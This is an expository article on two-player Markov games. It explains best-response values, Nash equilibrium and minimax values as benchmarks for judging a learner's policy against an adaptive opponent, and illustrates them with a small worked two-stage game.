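# Best response and Nash equilibrium as performance benchmarks in two-player Markov games with an adaptive opponent

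## Markov games, policies and returns

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of players who act over a series of steps in an environment that their actions change. At each step, the game is in some state and each player chooses an action. The state and the actions together determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Two robots playing soccer can be modeled this way, as can two shops that adjust their prices every week.

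In a two-player game, the score a policy (a rule for choosing actions) gets depends on what the other player does. A soccer program that wins nine matches in ten may be excellent or may have faced weak opponents, and its win rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Judging a policy therefore requires a benchmark to compare its score with.

Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille, in their 2015 article *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman's *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1994) brought it into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour from rewards. The standard model in that field could represent other agents only as a fixed part of the environment.

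### The model

One of the two players is the learner, whose results are under judgement, and the other is the opponent. A two-player Markov game then consists of

- a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state;
- for each state, a finite set of actions for the learner and another for the opponent;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, b), the chance that the game moves to state s′ when the learner plays a and the opponent plays b in state s;
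- a reward r(s, a, b) to the learner for that same combination;
- a horizon H, the number of steps in one run of the game, or else a discount factor, on which more below.

An episode is one complete run of the game. Each step follows the order given in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025). Both players see the current state, each draws an action at random from its own policy, the learner collects the reward, and the game moves to the next state. The players draw independently, and neither sees the other's action before choosing its own, so the learner can respond to the opponent's previous action but not to its current one. Games with alternating turns, such as chess, also fit this model, because the waiting player can be given a single action that does nothing.

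In a zero-sum game the opponent's reward is −r(s, a, b), so one reward function describes both players. The learner tries to maximize the total reward and the opponent tries to minimize it. This restriction rules out cooperation, as Littman acknowledged. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he doubted whether games without the zero-sum property can be meaningfully solved.

The return is the sum of the learner's rewards over an episode. With a finite horizon H, this sum has H terms and is finite. If the game has no fixed end, a reward t steps ahead is usually multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and strictly below 1. Littman points out that γ can also be read as the probability that the game continues after the current move. Kalogiannis (2021) explains in *Shapley's Stochastic Games* that Shapley's original games worked this way, with some chance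 of stopping at every step whatever the players did. If that chance is never below q and no reward exceeds M in absolute value, the expected total is at most M + (1−q)M + (1−q)²M + … = M/q. With rewards of at most 1 and a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each step, no policy has an expected return above 10. Without discounting, a game with no fixed end may have no optimal strategy, because it may always be better to postpone a risky action by one more step.

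With a finite horizon, unlike with discounting, the best way to play can depend on how many steps are left. A soccer team one goal down should play differently in the last minute than in the first, even with every player standing in the same place. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) notes that a rule based only on the state may therefore be suboptimal in the finite case, even for a player with no opponent, whereas in the discounted case an equilibrium in such rules always exists. Ablin and Cohen avoid this problem by giving every step its own set of states, so that the state includes the current step.

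### Policies and their value

A Markov policy sets action probabilities using only the current state and step, as when a goalkeeper dives left with probability one half at every penalty. A history-dependent policy can also use past states and both players' past actions from the same episode, as when the goalkeeper dives to whichever side the striker chose last time. An adaptive opponent changes its policy between episodes in response to how earlier ones went, which calls for separate benchmarks.

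Write μ for the learner's policy and ν for the opponent's. The value of the pair, V(μ, ν), is the learner's expected return when the two policies meet from the starting state. Chance enters through the learner's draws, the opponent's draws and the transitions, and the expectation averages over all of them. V(s; μ, ν) is the same quantity counted from state s onwards. For Markov policies it obeys the Bellman equation, which splits the future into the next step and everything after it:

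V(s; μ, ν) = Σ over a and b of μ(a | s) · ν(b | s) · [ r(s, a, b) + Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a, b) · V(s′; μ, ν) ]

In a discounted game, γ multiplies the second sum. With a finite horizon, we can use the equation to compute the values backward from the last step. Nothing follows that step, so the value of each state there is an average of rewards. Those values go into the equation for the step before, and so on back to the start.

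Two familiar models are special cases of Markov games. If there is only one state and the players move once, the game is a matrix game, a table of payoffs with a row for each learner action and a column for each opponent action. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example. If the opponent has only one action in every state, only the learner makes decisions, and the game is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker in reinforcement learning. Shapley's results of 1953 came before MDPs, which Littman dates to 1957. Littman had thought of Markov games as MDPs with a player added, but this history led him to conclude that the MDP is the restricted version.

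### The two-stage game

A small game, simple enough to solve by hand, will serve as the worked example throughout. It has three states and lasts at most two steps. In the starting state, s1, the learner picks A or B while the opponent picks L, R or M:

| State s1 | L | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | go to s2 | end, 0 | go to s3 |
| B | end, 0 | end, 2 | end, 1 |

The moves to s2 and s3 bring no reward themselves. In s2 both players choose again, the learner between U and D and the opponent between l and r, and the game ends with one of these payoffs to the learner:

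| State s2 | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| U | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 6 |

In s3 the learner chooses alone and receives a reward of either 3 or 1. The game is zero-sum, so the players' interests are opposed and the opponent loses whatever the learner receives. It is not fair because the learner's payoffs are never negative, so the opponent can never get a positive return.

On its own, s2 is a matrix game and s3 is an MDP with a single decision. All transitions are deterministic, and both players know the rules.

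If both players choose uniformly at random in every state, s2 is worth (3 + 0 + 0 + 6)/4 = 2.25 and s3 is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2. In s1 the six combinations of actions are equally likely and lead to 2.25, 0 and 2 in the top row and 0, 2 and 1 in the bottom row, so the value of this pair of policies is 7.25/6, or about 1.21. If the learner keeps its random policy and only the opponent changes, the learner earns an average of 1 against an opponent who always plays R, 1.5 against one who plays L and then r, and 0.75 against one who plays L and then l. The same policy therefore gets four different scores, depending on the opponent.

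### No policy is best against every opponent

In the two-stage game, no policy scores highest against every opponent, and considering just two opponents is enough to prove this. If such a policy existed, the learner could play it against any opponent, and it would matter little that scores vary with the opponent.

The first opponent plays L in s1 and l in s2. The most the learner can get against it is 3, by playing A and then U, because B ends the game at 0 and D in s2 gives 0. The second opponent always plays R, so A gives 0 and B gives 2. If the learner plays A in s1 with probability p, its return is at most 3p against the first opponent and exactly 2(1 − p) against the second. It therefore needs p = 1 to do as well as possible against the first and p = 0 to do as well as possible against the second. With p = ½ it gets at most 1.5 against the first and 1 against the second, less than the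 best available in both cases. Memory does not help, because the learner chooses in s1 on the first move of the episode, when there is no history.

A game may have no single policy that is best against every opponent, even when the learner knows every rule and payoff and lacks only the opponent's policy. This can happen even in a game with one state. Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with matching pennies, in which one player wins a dollar if two coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. That player should play heads against an opponent who always plays heads and tails against one who always plays tails, and no mixture of the two is best against both.

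Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, gives the classical proof that every finite discounted MDP, by contrast, has a policy that is best from every starting state and takes one fixed action in each state. The proof starts from any guess w at how much each state is worth and updates w(s) to the largest value, over the actions a, of r(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · w(s′). Applying this update to any two guesses multiplies the distance between them by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to the same values from any starting guess. A policy that picks a maximising action in each state earns exactly those values. No other policy earns more, even if it uses randomness or memory, because no action it picks after any history can beat the maximum. For a finite horizon, working backwards from the last step gives the same result, except that the best action may depend on the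 step.

The proof fails in a Markov game because the reward r(s, a, b) and the next state both depend on the opponent's action b, and so does which action has the largest value. In s1 of the two-stage game, that action is A if the opponent plays L and B if the opponent plays R. The difficulty disappears once the opponent's policy is fixed. If the opponent always plays L and then l, for instance, the game reduces to an MDP whose optimal policy takes A and then U. Neyman notes that this reduction works against any opponent who keeps to fixed action probabilities in each state. Solving the MDP gives the learner's best reply to a known opponent.

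Littman trained four policies for a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Against a player who moved at random, all four won between 99.3 and 99.5 per cent of completed games. Against a player that Littman had programmed by hand, they won 48.1, 53.7, 26.1 and 76.3 per cent. He then trained a new challenger against each fixed policy. The policy that had won 76.3 per cent lost every game against its challenger, while the one that had won 53.7 per cent still won 37.5 per cent. Littman attributed the 76.3 per cent score to luck, because that policy happened to have a defence that worked perfectly against the hand-built player. The experiment was small and the training had not fully converged, but the first two tests still seem inadequate for ranking the four policies.

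We still need a standard for how much a good policy would have earned. One candidate is the return of the learner's best response, the policy that does best against a particular opponent. This best-response value is 2 against the opponent who always plays R in the two-stage game. The other candidate is the minimax value, the largest expected return that the learner can guarantee whichever opponent it meets. In a zero-sum game, the minimax value equals the learner's return at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other.

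## Best response: the most that can be earned against a given opponent

A best response to an opponent's policy ν is a learner policy that earns at least as much against ν as any other policy does. Its return, V†(ν), is the best-response value:

V†(ν) = max over μ of V(μ, ν)

The maximum is over all policies the learner could use, including history-dependent ones. Several policies may achieve it, but its value is a single number. The definition uses only the learner's own reward, so it is the same whether or not the game is zero-sum.

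### Fixing the opponent's policy leaves an MDP

Suppose the opponent uses a Markov policy ν and the learner knows it. When the learner picks action a in state s, it can't see which action b the opponent is about to take, but it knows the probability of each. It can therefore work out its average reward and the average chance of reaching each next state:

r_ν(s, a) = Σ over b of ν(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

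P_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ over b of ν(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) uses these formulas to turn the game into an MDP with the same states and learner actions. The new transition probabilities still add up to 1 because they are weighted averages of probabilities that do. The opponent becomes part of the environment's randomness, so only the learner makes decisions. In state s, the opponent plays action b with the same probability whatever happened earlier in the episode, so every learner policy has the same expected return in this MDP as it has against ν in the game.

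With a finite horizon, backward induction solves the MDP. This is the Bellman equation again, with a maximum over the learner's actions in place of an average:

V†(s) = max over a of [ r_ν(s, a) + Σ over s′ of P_ν(s′ | s, a) · V†(s′) ]

Against a Markov opponent, working back from the last step and choosing a maximizing action in each state gives a best response. By Neyman's argument for MDPs, neither randomness nor memory can improve on it, so a deterministic Markov best response exists. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, state a slightly stronger form of the result, in which the same Markov policy attains the maximum from every state and step.

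In the two-stage game, this again gives A then U as the best response to the opponent who always plays L and then l, with a best-response value of 3.

That opponent never randomizes, so the calculation required no averaging over its actions. Against an opponent who picks uniformly at random in every state, U in s2 is worth 1.5 and D is worth 3. In s1, A leads to s2 and s3 a third of the time each, and both are worth 3, so A is worth 2. B ends the game with an average reward of 1. The best response is now to play A in s1 and D if the game reaches s2.

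| Opponent | Uniformly random learner earns | Best response | Best-response value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always R | 1 | B | 2 |
| L, then l | 0.75 | A, then U | 3 |
| L, then r | 1.5 | A, then D | 6 |
| Uniformly random | 1.21 | A, then D (or 3 in s3) | 2 |

The random learner earned its highest score, 1.5, against an opponent from whom the best response would have earned 6. This was also its largest shortfall from the best response.

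### Opponents whose memory the learner can track

A history-dependent opponent can change its behaviour within an episode in response to earlier play. The two-stage game is too short for this to matter, since the players reach s2 only after A and L. So let one episode consist of two rounds of the game, with the second starting at step three however the first ended.

One example is an opponent that opens the first round with L or R with equal probability and plays l in s2. In the second round it always plays R if the learner opened the first round with A, and L then l if the learner opened with B. The opponent's memory is one bit, which the learner knows because it is the learner's own opening action.

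We split the second round's s1 into two states, "s1 after A" and "s1 after B". The opponent's probabilities are fixed in each, so the averaging works as before. Playing B in the first state earns 2, and playing A then U in the second earns 3. In the first round, opening with A is therefore worth ½ · 3 + ½ · 0 + 2 = 3.5, and opening with B is worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 2 + 3 = 4. The best response opens with B, giving up half a point in the first round to earn one more point against a weaker opponent in the second.

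The same method works for any opponent whose memory is a finite machine. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025), in *Playing against a stationary opponent*, define such a machine by a finite set of internal states, a distribution over the initial one, a rule giving the probabilities of the next internal state from the current one and both players' actions, and a rule giving the machine's own action probabilities in each internal state. In a game with several states, the action probabilities can also depend on the game's state. If the learner can see the internal state, the pair (game state, internal state) is the state of an ordinary MDP. Often the learner doesn't need to see it, because a learner who knows the rules can work it out from both players' past actions when the machine starts in a known state and updates without randomness.

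Zhu and Lin study opponents whose actions depend on the current state and the last K steps. The learner adds those K steps to the state, dropping the oldest and appending the newest after every move. The resulting MDP has a deterministic solution, so Zhu and Lin conclude that a best response needs no more memory than the opponent has, even when the learner could remember everything. However, the number of states grows exponentially with K. In a game with one state and two actions per player, each step has four possible outcomes, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible records of ten steps.

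### Opponents whose memory is hidden

Now suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin before the episode. On heads it plays L then l throughout, and on tails it plays R. The learner knows this strategy but not the result of the toss.

Averaging the opponent's two policies state by state can give the wrong best response. The averaged opponent plays L or R with equal odds in s1 and, if we suppose that the tails policy would choose r in s2, l or r with equal odds there. In a single round, the best response to this averaged opponent is A then D, with a predicted return of ½ · 3 = 1.5. Against the real opponent, A then D earns 0, because the game reaches s2 only if the coin fell heads, and then the opponent always plays l. The real best response is A then U, which earns 3 on heads and 0 on tails, or 1.5 on average. Zhu and Lin prove that this kind of averaging can give the wrong return in games with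 several states.

Over two rounds, the learner also needs memory to earn the most. A Markov policy can't use what the opponent did in the first round, so its best option is to play A then U in both rounds, for an expected total of 3. A learner that remembers the opponent's first move knows the result of the coin flip in the second round. It then plays A then U if it saw L, and B if it saw R, so the second round is worth ½ · 3 + ½ · 2 = 2.5 and the expected total is 4.

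In general, the learner faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for a decision-maker who sees only part of the state. The full state is the game state together with the opponent's internal state. The learner can assign a probability to each internal state and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action it sees. Its best choice then depends on the game state, the step and those probabilities. Zhu and Lin find that the best response may need more than any fixed number of recent steps, because old evidence can remain relevant even though each policy the opponent might be using has a short memory.

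Zhu and Lin also prove that the averaging is harmless in a game with one state when every policy the opponent might have drawn is memoryless, but their proof covers only learners who ignore the history. Suppose that in repeated matching pennies the opponent tosses a coin once and then plays heads forever or tails forever. A learner who wants to match can watch one round and win all the rest. Against the averaged opponent, who tosses a coin every round, the learner would win only half of those rounds on average.

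Solving these problems can be very hard. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) show in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that a fixed history-dependent opponent can reproduce any POMDP. In their construction, the learner's action matters at one step, and the opponent's action at the next step determines what the learner will see. The opponent draws that action with the probabilities the POMDP would have given after the same history. If the horizon is finite and the opponent is known, the learner can treat each possible history as a state and work backwards, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. For infinite horizons, Zhu and Lin cite an earlier proof that no algorithm solves every POMDP exactly. These results assume that the learner knows the opponent's policy. Further lower bounds apply to learners who have to discover it from play.

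### What the best-response value measures

The best-response value is the most any learner can earn, on average, against a particular opponent. It is never below the minimax value V*, as Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, because the learner can always play a minimax policy.

The best-response value depends on the opponent as well as the game. In the two-stage game, it is 3 against an opponent who plays L then l and 6 against one who plays L then r, so a learner's shortfall can grow by 3 when the opponent changes, even if the learner plays the same way. Computing the value requires the opponent's policy in every state the learner could reach, including states the players don't normally visit.

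A best response with a high value can still be unsafe to play. A then U earns 3 against L then l, but it earns 0, the lowest payoff in the game, if the opponent switches to R or keeps playing L and switches from l to r. The uniformly random learner earned only 0.75 against the original opponent, but it earns 1 when that opponent switches to R. Exploitability is a separate quantity that measures how badly a policy can do against the worst opponent.

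### Responding to a wrong model

In practice the learner rarely knows the opponent's policy and responds to an estimate of it. Small errors in the estimate sometimes cause only a small loss. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) shows that the return of a fixed learner policy is continuous in the opponent's policy. Let M be the largest payoff in absolute value and N the number of options the opponent has. If the estimated probability of every option is within ε/(MN) of the true one, the predicted return of every learner policy is off by less than ε. The best response to the estimate therefore earns less than 2ε below the true best response.

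In a game with several steps, though, an option has to be a complete plan for the whole game. The opponent in the two-stage game has six plans (three actions in s1 times two in s2) and M is 6, so keeping ε at 0.6 requires every plan's probability to be right to within 0.6/36, or about 0.017. Each added state multiplies the number of plans, so the tolerance shrinks.

Small errors in the opponent model at each step can add up to a large loss. Suppose a 50-step path pays 100 if the opponent makes the expected move every time and nothing otherwise, while a safe alternative pays 50. If the model gives the expected move a probability of 1, the best response to the model takes the path. If the true probability is 0.95, the path succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, about 0.08, so its expected payoff is about 8.

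A model can also be exactly right in every observed state and wrong elsewhere. Suppose the learner has watched the opponent who plays L then l, but only in games where the learner's side played B. The learner sees L every time but never sees play reach s2, so the modeller has to guess what the opponent does there. If the guess is equal odds for l and r, the best response to the model is A then D, which has a predicted return of 3 but actually earns 0. Maximizing against a model makes this failure more likely because it sends play towards states the model overrates.

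Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, ran into the same problem in two-player limit Texas hold'em poker. Poker hides the opponent's cards, so it isn't a Markov game in the sense used here, but fixing the opponent's policy still leaves a problem with one decision-maker. They modelled a poker program from the frequencies of its actions over a million games, and assumed that it would call in any situation they had not seen. They then computed a range of responses, from cautious ones up to a full best response to the model. As the responses approached the full best response, they kept improving against the model but did markedly worse against the program itself. A million games of the program playing against itself were useless for building the model, because the program avoided many situations and the model had to assume it would call in them.

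The opponent may also change. Ganzfried and Sun mention opponents who improve, who adapt to the learner, or who play conservatively at first so that the learner will respond to a style they are about to drop. A response that beats one opponent can lose to another, as an earlier experiment showed. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, computed approximate best responses to seven poker programs and played each response against all seven. Every response beat its own target, by 33 to 2,170 millibets per hand (a millibet is a thousandth of a small bet), but most lost to the other programs. The response that won 2,170 from a weak program called A60 lost between 305 and 701 to each of the others. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

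Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same algorithm and differed only in how many iterations it had run. Against S1239, the response to S1239 won 106 millibets per hand and the response to S1399 won 75, about 30 per cent less.

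## Nash equilibrium and the minimax value

The best-response value changes with the opponent, so it can't serve as a fixed standard for the learner. The minimax value V* depends only on the game. We can reach it through a pair of policies that hold each other in place. A pair (μ*, ν*) is a Nash equilibrium if each policy is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing policy alone. In a zero-sum game the opponent's best response is the policy that makes the learner's return as small as possible, and the definition becomes

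V(μ, ν*) ≤ V(μ*, ν*) ≤ V(μ*, ν), for every learner policy μ and every opponent policy ν.

The left inequality means that the learner has no better reply to ν*, and the right one means that the opponent has no better reply to μ*.

All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the learner the same return. By the right inequality, μ* earns at least V(μ*, ν*) against any opponent, so the learner can guarantee that much. By the left inequality, no learner policy earns more than that against ν*, so no policy can guarantee more. The return at every equilibrium is therefore V*, the largest return the learner can guarantee.

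Equilibrium policies are also interchangeable: if (μ₁, ν₁) and (μ₂, ν₂) are equilibria, then so is (μ₁, ν₂). Under this pair, the learner gets at least V* because μ₁ guarantees it, and at most V* because ν₂ never allows more. Neither player can then do better by switching. A learner can therefore compute a minimax policy alone, without knowing which equilibrium policy the opponent will play.

These arguments take it for granted that an equilibrium exists, which is harder to show.

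### The minimax theorem

In s2 of the two-stage game, taken on its own, the learner gets 3 from U against l, 6 from D against r, and 0 from the other combinations. If the learner had to commit to one action and the opponent could see it, the learner would get 0 either way. If the opponent had to commit first, it would choose l and the learner would get 3. In any game, the learner does at least as well when the opponent commits first as when the learner does, because going second never hurts. Here the two values differ, and no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium, because the opponent answers U with r, the learner answers r with D, the opponent answers D with l, and the learner answers l with U.

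The gap disappears when both players can randomize. If the learner plays U with probability p, it expects 3p against l and 6(1 − p) against r. The smaller of these is largest at p = 2/3, where both equal 2. If the opponent plays l with probability 2/3, the learner expects 2 from either action. So the learner can guarantee 2, and the opponent can hold it to 2. The learner plays D, the action with the largest payoff, only a third of the time, because if it played D more often, the opponent could hold it below 2 by choosing l.

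Von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomizing closes the gap in every finite matrix game. In the form given by Thuijsman, in *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, the minimax theorem says that for every payoff matrix there are a learner mixture x* and an opponent mixture y* that are best responses to each other. It follows that

max over x of min over y of (expected payoff) = min over y of max over x of (expected payoff).

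This common number is the value of the matrix, written val.

Littman shows how to find it by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. The learner looks for the largest v and for probabilities μ(a), adding up to 1, such that

Σ over a of μ(a) · payoff(a, b) ≥ v for every opponent action b.

The learner's linear program needs only one constraint per opponent action, because the payoff against a mix of actions is an average of the payoffs against each one. The dual of this program is the opponent's problem of finding the smallest upper bound it can enforce on the learner's expected payoff. A linear program and its dual have the same optimal value, which is one way to prove the minimax theorem.

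### Why Markov games need a separate argument

Von Neumann's theorem relies on the expected payoff being bilinear, meaning linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed. Liu and colleagues point out that the return of a Markov game is generally not bilinear in the two players' Markov policies.

The two-stage game shows why. Against the opponent who plays L then l, the policy A then U earns 3 and the policy B then D earns 0. If we average the two policies state by state, the learner plays A half the time in s1 and U half the time in s2. If its expected payoff were linear in the policy, it would earn 1.5. It earns ½ · ½ · 3 = 0.75 instead, because the chance of collecting the 3 is the product of its probabilities of playing A and U.

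With a finite horizon, the learner can get around this by drawing a complete plan before the episode begins, with one action for every situation it might face. In the two-stage game, the learner has eight such plans and the opponent has six. The expected return is linear in the probabilities of the plans, so the game becomes one large matrix game and von Neumann's theorem applies. Sorin notes this reduction for finite games with a fixed number of stages. The learner can do equally well by randomizing as it goes, provided its action probabilities can depend on the history. For example, a coin toss between "A then U" and "B then D" is equivalent to playing A half the time in s1 and always playing U in s2, since a learner who has reached s2 must have drawn the plan that starts with A. This policy has an expected return of 1.5.

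However, every added state multiplies the number of plans, and the large matrix doesn't reveal whether the players need memory.

### Shapley's operator

Shapley avoided both difficulties by solving one state at a time. Suppose we already know how much each possible next state is worth, and write V(s′) for that number. Then we can replace the future by its value, and the choice in state s becomes an ordinary matrix game. Shapley's operator T solves this matrix game at every state:

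(TV)(s) = val over a and b of [ r(s, a, b) + γ · Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a, b) · V(s′) ]

The entries in the brackets are fixed numbers, so the expected payoff is bilinear in the two players' probabilities at s, and von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. The formula is the Bellman equation for a best response with val in place of the maximum.

With a finite horizon, γ is 1 and backward induction works as it does for an MDP, except that each state is a matrix game. At every state, the learner's mixture guarantees it at least the value of that state's matrix, and the opponent's mixture holds the learner to at most that value, so the two policies form an equilibrium of the whole game. Both policies are Markov, and memory doesn't help against a Markov opponent, so the pair remains an equilibrium when the players may use the history.

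### The two-stage game solved

In s3 the learner chooses alone and takes 3. The value of s2 is 2, with the learner playing U and the opponent playing l two thirds of the time. Putting these values into s1 gives

| State s1 | L | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If the learner plays A with probability p, it expects 2p against L, 2(1 − p) against R and 1 + 2p against M. The smallest of the three is largest at p = ½, where the learner expects 1 against L or R and 2 against M. The opponent never plays M, since that would give the learner an extra point. If the opponent plays L and R with equal probability, the learner expects 1 from either A or B. The minimax value of the two-stage game is therefore V* = 1.

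The best-response value against this opponent is also 1, and every learner policy earns it, including the one that always plays A and then U.

The learner still has to randomize, because the opponent's policy must also be a best response to the learner's. If the learner always played A, the opponent would switch to R and hold it to 0, and if the learner always played B, the opponent would do the same by switching to L, so no deterministic learner policy can guarantee more than 0. The opponent also has to randomize to hold the learner below 2, the learner's best-response value against R. Each player's equilibrium mixture makes the other player indifferent between the actions it uses. Littman notes that games with alternating turns always have a deterministic optimal policy, because the player who moves doesn't have to guess a simultaneous move.

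### Equilibrium from the start and at every state

Suppose the learner keeps its mixtures in s1 and s2 but would take 1 instead of 3 in s3. Against this learner, M gives ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1, the same as L and R, so the opponent still cannot gain by leaving its equilibrium policy. The learner cannot gain by changing its policy either, because play never reaches s3. The two policies are therefore an equilibrium from s1 with the same value of 1, even though the learner would give up 2 points in s3. If the opponent played M by mistake, this learner would average 1, while a learner that takes 3 would average 2.

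*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, no player can gain by changing strategy alone when the game begins from the starting distribution of states. In the second, called a perfect equilibrium, this holds from every state, including those that play never reaches. Backward induction produces a perfect equilibrium because it solves the matrix game in every state.

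In a zero-sum game, both kinds of equilibrium give V* at the start. The difference matters more when the players' interests are only partly opposed. Suppose a shop threatens to sell below cost if a rival opens next door, and the rival stays away. Neither gains by changing its plan alone, so this is an equilibrium from the start. But if the rival did open, the shop would lose money by carrying out the threat. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* that requiring equilibrium at every state rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

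### Discounted games and the contraction argument

A discounted game has no last step to start from, so Shapley started from any guess V₀ and applied T repeatedly. Each application, called a sweep, updates every state once.

Suppose two matrices of the same shape differ by at most d in every entry. If a learner uses its best mixture for one matrix in the other, its guaranteed payoff falls by at most d, so the other matrix's value is at most d lower. The same holds with the matrices swapped, so the two values differ by at most d. Now let V and W be two guesses that differ by at most D at any state. The matrices that T builds from them have the same rewards, and their future terms differ by at most γD, so their values also differ by at most γD. Because γ < 1, the sweeps converge from any starting guess to the only values that satisfy TV = V, as in Neyman's argument for MDPs.

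These are the minimax values of the discounted game. Each player has an optimal stationary policy, which plays the same mixture of actions every time the game reaches a given state. To find it, we solve the matrix game at each state once more, using the final values.

After t sweeps the error is at most γᵗ times the initial error. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps cut the error at least a hundredfold, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing the same reduction takes 459 sweeps. If we start from zero and no reward exceeds M in absolute value, the initial error is at most M/(1 − γ), so the error after t sweeps is at most γᵗ · M/(1 − γ), the bound Kalogiannis derives. When M is 1 and γ is 0.9, this bound is just under 0.1 after 44 sweeps. If we start from zero, the t-th sweep also gives the exact value of the same discounted game cut off after t steps.

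In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through a two-state example with γ = 0.9, in which play alternates between the states whatever the players do. One state is matching pennies, with value 0, and the other has the matrix [0, 3; 2, −1], with value 1. The minimax values therefore satisfy V(0) = 0.9 · V(1) and V(1) = 1 + 0.9 · V(0), so V(0) is about 4.737 and V(1) about 5.263. Iterating these equations from zero gives 4.691 for the first state after 44 rounds. Garrido-Merchán also evaluates a pair of policies that earns the learner 6.711 from that state. The extra 1.974 over the minimax value means that the opponent wasn't playing a best response, not that the learner played well.

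Repeated sweeps approach the values but may never reach them exactly. Thuijsman gives a four-state game whose discounted value, with payoffs scaled by 1 − γ, is (1 − √(1 − γ²))/γ. At γ = 0.9 this is an irrational number, about 0.627, although every reward and probability in the game is rational. A linear program with rational data has a rational optimum, so no single linear program with such data can produce this value. A single linear program can solve a discounted MDP. For a zero-sum Markov game, *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) instead derives a non-convex problem, because the unknown values multiply the unknown probabilities.

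### Learning the values from play

The operator requires the rewards and transition probabilities, but Littman's minimax-Q algorithm learns without knowing the transition probabilities. Its table Q(s, a, b) estimates the learner's return from playing a against b in state s and playing optimally afterwards. When the learner receives reward r and reaches state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a, b) part of the way towards r + γ · V(s′). It then treats the entries for s as a matrix game and solves a linear program to get a new V(s) and a new mixture for the learner in s. Ordinary Q-learning takes the largest entry instead of solving a matrix game, so it learns a deterministic policy, and in a game like s2 any such policy has a perfect counter.

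Littman tested the algorithm on the soccer game but did not prove that it converges. Garrido-Merchán credits the proof to Szepesvári and Littman in 1999. The proof requires the learning rate to shrink at a suitable speed and every pair of actions to be tried infinitely often in every state. The training opponent must therefore keep trying all its actions in every state, though it doesn't have to play well. Each update requires solving a linear program, which Littman regarded as a drawback because learning takes so many steps.

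### Long-run averages and the Big Match

The contraction argument needs γ below 1. When the learner instead maximizes its undiscounted average reward over an infinite game, good stationary policies may not exist. The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. At each step the learner continues or stops, while the opponent chooses left or right. Continuing pays the learner 1 against left and 0 against right, and the game goes on. Stopping fixes the learner's payoff permanently, at 0 against left and 1 against right.

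If the opponent tosses a fair coin at every step, the learner averages ½ whatever it does. But no Markov policy guarantees the learner more than 0. Under such a policy, the chance of stopping at each step doesn't depend on what the opponent has done, so an opponent who knows the policy can work out these chances in advance. For any small ε, there is some step after which the learner has less than an ε chance of stopping. The opponent plays left up to that step and right from then on. If the learner stops before the switch, it gets 0 forever. If it never stops, it gets 0 at every step after the switch, so its average tends to 0. It gets 1 forever only if it stops after the switch, which happens with probability below ε.

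In 1968, Blackwell and Ferguson found a policy with memory that does better. As Thuijsman describes it, the learner stops with probability ε²(1 − ε)ᵏ, where k is the number of times the opponent has chosen left minus the number of times it has chosen right, or 0 if that is negative. The learner becomes less likely to stop while the opponent favours left, which is when continuing is rewarded and stopping is dangerous. For every ε, a policy of this kind guarantees an average of at least ½ − ε. No policy guarantees exactly ½, so the game has a value but no Nash equilibrium.

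Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, extended the result to every zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions. For any ε > 0, each player has a policy that comes within ε of the value, both in the endless game and in every finite game that is long enough. Their construction divides the game into blocks. In each block the player uses an optimal policy for a discounted game, then resets the discount rate for the next block according to the payoffs so far. Bewley and Kohlberg had already shown, in *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games*, that the average value of a finite game as its length grows and the scaled value of a discounted game as its discount rate falls to zero approach the same limit.

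Optimal play doesn't always require memory. Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, proves that optimal stationary policies exist when every pair of stationary policies leads play into a single recurring set of states, whatever the starting state. The Big Match fails this condition because stopping can lead to either of two permanent outcomes.

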